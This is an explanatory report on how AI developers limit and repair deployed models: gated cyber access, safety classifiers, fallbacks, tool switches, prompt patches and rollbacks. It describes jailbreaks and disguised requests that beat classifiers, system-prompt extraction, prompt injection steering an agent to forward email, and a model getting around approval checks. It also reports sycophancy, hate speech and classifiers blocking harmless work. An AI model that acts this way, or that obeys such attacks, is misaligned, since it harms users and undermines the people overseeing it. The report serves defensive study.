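Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions but does not list. By then the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with the model. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

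OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added further levels for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must provide a government document and pass know-your-customer checks like those banks use. OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Organisations must explain their professional use of the model.

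By May 2026 OpenAI had three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares. The standard GPT-5.5 refused a request for code that exploits a published software flaw, and offered defensive help instead. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the code but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification, also ran the code against the target. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

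In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers for security companies. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers tasks such as simulated attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare. They can use the models on behalf of their customers but cannot give those customers access. This rule lets organisations that OpenAI hasn't vetted benefit from the models, and means OpenAI has far fewer accounts to monitor.

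Tiers also allow a sanction milder than a ban. From 1 September 2026, individual members had to log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who did not would return to standard access and keep ChatGPT. During an incident, an operator could similarly close the most permissive tier while it investigates and leave the ordinary service running. Defenders who depend on the permissive tier would lose it too. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* warns that such organisations come to rely on an outside company's access rules for their own security.

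Vetting shows who a customer is and what they say they intend to do, but the customer can still misuse the model. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and that it combines them with other safeguards. It may also restrict permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. Botcrawl gives the examples of customers whose data OpenAI agrees not to keep and customers who reach the model through another company's platform.

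The early record on misuse is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of them, a case of illicit copying, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of that period, and the report covers only activity that Anthropic detected.

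Approved lists are also hard to expand fast enough to meet demand. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, roughly a thousand times as many as had access in June. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). A longer list reaches more defenders but gives an attacker more accounts to steal and more organisations to impersonate. Restricting access may also protect people only temporarily, since Anthropic predicted in June that within 6 to 12 months many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos and could release them without comparable safeguards.

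## Blocking dangerous requests and switching off features and tools

A developer can also leave an account open and block only its dangerous requests, or remove a single feature such as image generation. Blocking individual requests depends on an automated system that classifies each one and sometimes makes mistakes. Removing a feature avoids those mistakes, but honest users lose the feature too.

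### What safety classifiers read

A safety classifier blocks an exchange when its danger score crosses a threshold. Anthropic's earlier system had two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. Attackers got past it by disguising requests or answers so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. It scores the prompt first, then scores each new piece of the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes.

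Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts to attack the old pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. That is about half as many per attempt, but two is too few to measure the improvement precisely.

The new classifier took about 50% more computing power to run, so the team put a lighter one in front of it. The lighter classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a slower and more accurate one, which decides what to block. In the final version, the first check is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations, and it needs almost no extra computing power. On real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original system.

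Classifiers also check material that the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, this includes files, web search results, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and content from connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email, so a document that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. If an account has recently made many risky-looking requests about hacking or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, even on unrelated subjects.

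### Thresholds and safety margins

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers often decide what share of harmless requests they are willing to block, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set theirs to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The same threshold can produce a different false alarm rate on other traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, then ran them on a second collection of harmless prompts, and they flagged 2.0 to 3.6%. A developer that moves a classifier to a new product could therefore see its false alarm rate double or triple.

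For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a hired expert tries to break into a client's systems | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
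| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testers do legitimate work, but their requests look like an attacker's, and the classifier cannot detect whether a tester has the client's permission. Anthropic planned to block such requests until it had better ways to give access only to people it had vetted.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin allows for errors in the classifier's scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. A developer that wants to stop every request whose true score is 60 or more has to block everything the classifier scores at 45 or above, including many requests whose true score is below 60.

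Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and a margin also limits the damage from minor ones. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request. If a jailbreak lowers a request's score by just a few points, it lets through only requests near the threshold, which are probably harmless. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 to be of this minor kind. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would defeat the margin.

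Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any of its earlier launches, and at first it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company would otherwise have had to delay the whole model's release for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

### The classifier added in June 2026

The US government ordered restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained another classifier. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it announced that the classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests would go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The tradeoff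 was that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic had studied and trained the classifier to recognise. The classifier could do much worse against a technique that nobody has reported. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which Anthropic said had increased, but did not say by how much.

In broader tests before the June launch, Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers, who spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results suggest that the safeguards were hard to defeat, but they don't measure the share of everyday misuse that gets through.

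The detection rate is difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous requests in real traffic. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) approximated it by comparing two detection methods. They had Fable 5 assess each conversation after answering, and it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It flagged 94% of the high-priority cases. The comparison leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed, so the true detection rate could be lower. Because the assessments come after the answer, they help investigators find abusers but do not block the request.

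A classifier may also add less protection than its detection rate suggests, because models would refuse many dangerous requests without it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors more often flagged requests the model had refused than requests it had answered.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier that judges 99% of requests correctly can still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that detects 99% of harmful requests blocks 990 of them. If it also blocks 1% of harmless requests, it blocks 99,990 of those, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests are harmful.

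Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to 10 million requests, with a detection rate of 99% throughout.

| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
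| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 990 | about 5,000 | 16.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |

Perfect detection would add only ten correct blocks to the first row. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps far more. But when 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the classifier could block only about 1 in every 10,000 harmless requests if half of its blocks are to be correct.

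Psychologists call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested models as monitors, assuming that 8% of cases were bad, a much higher share than in the example above. Even so, fewer than half of the alarms from two of the models were correct.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that the problem gets worse when attacks are rarer. It tested systems that look for agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. When 0.1% were attacks, it raised about 250. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alarms were correct when the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct when the harmless cases resembled attacks. Security professionals' work also resembles attacks, so a classifier will probably be wrong about them more often than about other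 users.

A single block is therefore weak evidence against the person who sent the request. OpenAI tells users that seeing a safety notice does not by itself mean they have broken its rules. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they might appear, because false alarms often affect the same person repeatedly. A classifier that mistakes a virologist's question for a weapons query will probably make the same mistake with that person's next question.

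### What false alarms cost

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share was much higher for people in the affected fields. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable rejected even tasks like reading a blog post if they had any connection to cybersecurity.

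In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, and none on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and covered only one point in time, but it suggests that the biology classifier responded more to a question's subject than to its danger. In a larger test, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases.

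Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks in several steps. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding agent about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from newly allowing the model to look for software flaws, not from a more accurate classifier. In early tests of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the two cybersecurity reductions multiply, about one block remains for every six under Fable 5, but Anthropic measured them on different sets of products.

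Blocking fewer requests could also mean missing more attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, which it had commissioned two outside organisations to test.

Averages can also hide new problems, because a classifier update can help most users and still make the model useless for a particular task. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that hides questions in stories, recorded blocks on 206 of 600 attempts with Fable 5 but on 585 of 600 with Fable 5.1. The newer model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that reached it, so it could evidently do the task.

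In an incident, an operator can impose a broad block quickly and narrow it later, if it accepts that honest users will wait much longer for a precise one. Anthropic could block nearly all biology questions from the first day, but took about two months to allow most of the harmless ones again.

### Where blocked requests go

Sending a blocked request to a fallback model makes a false alarm less disruptive. With Fable 5.2, blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. By default, Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user. The weaker model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

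API customers have to turn on fallback to another model themselves. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* reports that none of the 1,945 refused questions it logged reached Opus 4.8, though they had been expected to. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps moved a flagged prompt to Opus 4.8, but the API refused it outright unless the customer had enabled a retry.

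Users keep much of the stronger model's benefit when fallback is on. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that Fable 5 with fallback scored 0.92 on a test of reasoning from examples, compared with 0.74 for Opus 4.8 alone.

Falling back to a weaker model helps less on long tasks, because one false alarm can downgrade the rest of an agent's task. After a fallback on the API, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so that customers do not pay for attempts that would probably fail again. If each step has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 39% chance of at least one. False alarms cluster by subject, so the real chance is lower for most tasks and much higher for some.

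Falling back to a weaker model also requires spare capacity, because the customer gets a refusal if that model has reached its rate limit. An operator that suddenly widens a classifier during an incident would send a surge of requests to the weaker model, so the operator needs to reserve computing power beforehand.

Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only if that model cannot do the dangerous task or refuses to. For the technique in the Amazon report, Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, so sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would change little unless its safeguards stopped them. Anthropic used the same result to argue that the technique had exposed no unusual capability. If so, the new classifier mostly protected against related requests that Fable 5 is more capable of carrying out than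 Opus 4.8.

Some requests get no fallback, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic now blocks outright. Anthropic charges for many of these refusals, and for biology refusals, to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before the model produces any output, because false alarms are more common there.

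When a request is flagged, some of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models pause for an additional check and then either continue or withhold the answer. In some cases the user can choose to retry with a weaker model, and OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user.

Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing advanced AI models, and not to tell the user (Willison, 2026). The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An honest customer would have received poor work without knowing why. After the criticism in June, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals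 altogether.

### Switches for features and tools

A feature switch needs no judgement about individual requests. If an operator turns off image generation, the model cannot produce a harmful image through that service, however cleverly somebody writes the prompt. All the harmless images stop as well. The operator also has to consider what remains possible after the switch:

| Feature | What the switch stops | What may remain |
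|---|---|---|
| Image generation | New images and edits | Other apps that use the same image model; images already made |
| Web access | Searches and page visits | Programs that can reach the internet; text that users paste in |
| Code execution | Programs running on the developer's machines | Code that the model writes and the user runs elsewhere |
| Memory | Saving and recalling notes between conversations | Notes already stored, unless the operator deletes them |
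| Connectors | Reading from and acting on services such as email | The permission to use the service, until somebody revokes it |

An operator can turn off a tool by leaving it out of the list of tools that the model receives with each request. The model may still write a call to that tool, for example because it appeared earlier in the conversation, so the software that carries out tool calls must also reject any call to it. This check prevents the action whatever the model writes.

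Telling the model not to use a tool is weaker than switching the tool off, because it works only as long as the model obeys. If a model handles a million tasks a day and ignores the instruction in 1 of every 10,000, it will use the forbidden tool 100 times a day.

Attackers can make a model more likely to disobey its operator by hiding instructions in material the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. If the operator has only told the model not to send email, the model might follow the hidden instruction instead. Software that rejects every call to the email connector prevents the model from sending email through the connector even then.

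Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints in pursuit of a user's goals. It can still sometimes get around requests for human approval and automated checks on its actions. Controls outside the model therefore need testing too, because the model can use gaps in badly built ones.

One such gap appears when two tools can do the same thing. If an operator disables web search but leaves code execution running with internet access, the model can still fetch a page by writing a short program. To cut the model off from the web, the operator also has to block network connections from the machines that run its code.

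Turning off a tool in the middle of a task can cause problems. If a travel assistant has paid for a flight and then loses access to the hotel booking system, the traveller has a flight but no hotel. For tools that spend money or change records, an operator could instead refuse new tasks and let current ones finish, unless those tasks are the source of the harm.

### Grok's image tools in January 2026

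Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In early January 2026, people were using it on a large scale to undress women and children in photographs, with prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". The researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of images that Grok's account posted on X and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody, while the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). At Grok's rate, each day's delay in stopping this would add about 160,000 images.

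On 9 January, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This confined the feature to people who had provided full account and payment details (Figueiredo, 2026, *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*). The company wanted to prevent anonymous abuse, according to Kapoor (2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Musk had said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

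The limit removed the feature from most users on X, but people who did not pay could still reach Grok's image tools by other routes, and subscribers could still make the same images as before. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, objected that people could easily use false details and temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards did nothing to stop the images. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The UK prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

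On 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal.

These measures addressed the harm more directly than the paywall, but each has a weakness. The editing block depends on software recognising both a real person and revealing clothing, which any classifier can get wrong. The country-level block depends on the user's location, which a proxy server can disguise. X's statement also named only the Grok account and Grok within X, so it did not cover the separate Grok app and website. The European Commission said it would assess whether the changes protected people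 in the EU.

xAI could instead have switched off image generation on every route while it built the filter. In many cases a total switch would mostly punish honest users, but Oh found that sexualised content made up 85% of the images Grok produced. By that count, the switch would have cost about one other image for every six sexualised ones it stopped. In the earlier base-rate example, the classifier blocked about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one.

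The 85% figure may overstate the case for switching the feature off. Oh examined only what Grok's account posted on X, and a sexually suggestive image is not always unlawful or made without consent. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that just over half showed people in "minimal attire", of whom 2% appeared to be minors. Even at that lower share, switching the feature off temporarily would have blocked more of these images than other images, without needing a filter to recognise them.

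## Changing the system prompt and returning to an earlier version

Some faults affect most of what a model writes, so an operator cannot isolate them by adding a filter or turning off a feature. A model that flatters its users, for example, may do so on any subject. The two fastest repairs are a prompt patch, which changes the model's standing instructions but not its weights, and a rollback, which sends users' requests to an earlier version.

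### Prompt patches

The system prompt accompanies every request, so a patch to it takes effect as soon as the servers have the new wording. Developers also edit system prompts to make routine changes. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in January 2026 to make the model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A patch to the system prompt does not remove the tendency the model learned in training. The model may fail to follow the new instruction in some answers, or apply it too broadly, so that an instruction against flattery makes it needlessly harsh. Conversations that began before the patch are harder to repair, because the model's earlier answers remain in its context and it may continue in the same manner.

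### Rollbacks and spare capacity

To roll a model back, the operator loads the older weights onto some machines and checks that they work. It then sends a small share of requests to those machines, watches for errors, and raises the share in steps until the older version handles all requests. Developers often release new versions the same way, so a fault caught early affects fewer users.

Both versions have to run at once during the change, so the operator needs spare servers. Suppose a service uses 1,000 servers and has 100 spare, and both versions need the same hardware. The operator loads the old version onto the spare servers and moves a tenth of the traffic to them. This frees 100 servers, which the operator reloads with the old version for the next tenth. If each round takes two hours, the ten rounds take 20 hours. With 250 spare servers, the operator would need only four rounds, or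 eight hours. An operator without enough spare servers could free some by tightening rate limits first, though this would slow honest users.

The operator also needs to have kept an older version that still works with the rest of the service. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a separate editing window, from GPT-5.5 Instant and moved its functions into the chat. Restoring an older model after a change like this could mean restoring part of the old app too. Safety classifiers can also depend on a particular version of the model. The first check in Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses the main model's internal calculations, so an operator who changed the weights would probably have to change that check too.

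OpenAI returned GPT-4o to ChatGPT after the troubled launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, then retired it from the app in February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). A developer can quickly return to a retired version only if it has kept the weights and the software needed to run them.

### Pinned versions

API customers can often choose whether to follow a developer's updates. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that customers could get the updated model under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Customers who want stable behaviour can instead pin their software to a dated version, which stays the same when the developer updates the "latest" one.

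Pinning a model version protects customers from a faulty update, but it also keeps them from receiving a repair. If a customer has pinned the faulty version, pointing the "latest" name back to an earlier version doesn't change the model that customer uses. The operator has to withdraw the pinned version or redirect its name to another one, and either change may break the customer's product.

Customers may also have saved a version's name in many places. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from its coding agent, Codex, it told customers to update their default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Customers had a month to do this, according to OpenAI's Serbian-language release notes, *Белешке о издању*. During an incident, the operator might have to make the change for them.

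A developer that offers its model through several companies' platforms has to repair each one separately. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). In August and early September 2025, users reported worse answers, which Anthropic traced to three infrastructure bugs (InfoQ, 2025). One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. FAUN.dev (2025) lists the repair as complete on Vertex AI on 16 September and on Bedrock on 18 September.

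### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring the update, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, the rollback reached all free users first, and paid users were still waiting for it on Tuesday.

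Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The user test may have missed the fault because people often like flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. The user test also relied partly on ratings and preferences, and a fault that pleases users can raise the scores meant to reveal it. A slower rollout would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had watched different measures or listened to its expert testers.

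In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports what may be the wording of the prompts, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the later one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that telling a model not to flatter people might only teach it to avoid flattery when it would be obvious. Willison (2025) described the prompt change as a temporary fix while OpenAI restored the older model.

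The older model was probably somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version only as having "more balanced behavior". Users also lost any improvements from the update, whose intended benefits included better use of memory and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. If an update introduces a new fault and fixes an old one, rolling it back also undoes the fix.

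### Detection time and repair time

A rough calculation shows how much each delay mattered. Let *s*(*t*) be the share of traffic that the faulty version handles at time *t*. If each answer has the same chance of being harmful and total traffic is steady, the harm is proportional to

∫ *s*(*t*) d*t*.

Suppose the rollout and rollback each took one day at a steady pace, and the faulty version handled all traffic for the three days between them, ending Monday night. Its total use would equal 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4 days at full traffic.

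An instant rollback on Monday night would have saved the equivalent of half a day of harm. Noticing the fault a day earlier and responding just as quickly would have saved a full day. If the prompt patch on Sunday night halved the harm from each answer, it saved the equivalent of 0.75 days, more than an instant rollback a day later would have. OpenAI gave no figure for the patch's effect, but the example shows why an operator should not wait for a complete repair before trying a partial one.

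OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. In September 2026 it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Stopping a faulty model before launch avoids a rollback, but this is possible only if tests detect the fault.

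### Grok's prompts in 2025

xAI's incidents with Grok show how a prompt can cause a fault as quickly as it can repair one. In February 2025, Grok stopped naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation after somebody changed its prompt. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee on its staff. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softened even after xAI removed the instructions. This suggests that something other than the prompt was also affecting them, though xAI did not explain what.

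At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made another unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI restored the previous prompt. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised further checks on prompt changes, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public copies of Grok's prompts.

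The altered prompt may have had an unintended effect. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that Grok might have been applying a reported instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", although xAI did not confirm a connection. A hurried patch could cause similar trouble, because a broad instruction affects answers on subjects nobody has tested.

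A larger incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to software that feeds into Grok's account on X brought old instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said it had noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. If that means between 6 a.m. and noon, the company took 7 to 13 hours to notice it and another 3 to 9 to disable the bot.

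Staff removed instructions one at a time and ran other experiments to find the cause. According to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), three lines were responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together they led Grok to repeat and reinforce hate speech from other posts in the same thread. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system. It restored the account on Saturday 12 July, four days after freezing it (Dataconomy, 2025). Finding which lines to change and testing the result can take days, even though the edit itself is quick.

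An operator can avoid that diagnosis by restoring an earlier configuration, provided the earlier one is sound. xAI had separately changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to encourage politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links Grok's instructions to the hate speech. If the weekend change contributed, restoring the version from the afternoon of 7 July would have left part of the cause in place.

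Outsiders could not have found the whole cause in xAI's published prompts. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness never appeared in the published prompts' history, and pointed out that xAI updated the public copies by hand. A regulator or auditor checking a prompt patch therefore needs a record of the prompt actually running on the servers.

xAI used another patch a few days later for Grok 4, its new model. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt to address both problems.

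In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk said he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected a newly trained model to do better. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X was again investigating racist posts by Grok in March 2026. xAI may have changed both the model and the prompt by then, so the new posts are weak evidence about whether the 2025 patches worked.

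### Three reversals in Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for three faults in its coding agent in spring 2026. The faults made the agent less useful but not more dangerous, and Anthropic fixed them by changing instructions, settings and software, without changing the model's weights. The API was unaffected.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It removed the line on 20 April.

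The two earlier faults lasted longer. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, to shorten users' wait for answers. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so the agent kept losing its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

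Because the faults affected different users at different times, they looked like one vague decline in quality. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in its own use or evaluations. The table compares these faults with others from OpenAI and xAI.

| Fault | Change went live | Operator reversed or stopped it | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
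| Claude Code's word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24–25 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 | About 5 days |
| Claude Code's repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking's accidentally shortened reasoning | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 days |
| Claude Code's lower default reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |

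The cases are few, and companies choose which incidents to describe in detail. Even so, the obvious faults in Grok and GPT-4o ended within days, while some subtler ones lasted for weeks. A dangerous fault that users do not notice or complain about could also last for weeks, even if the operator can roll the model back quickly.

Anthropic has promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it will also use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which staff watch a change before extending it. Such checks would delay an emergency patch, but the unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt show the risk of letting one person edit a live prompt without review. A developer could let staff on duty restore a recently used prompt immediately, but require a second person to approve new wording.

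### Harm that remains after a repair

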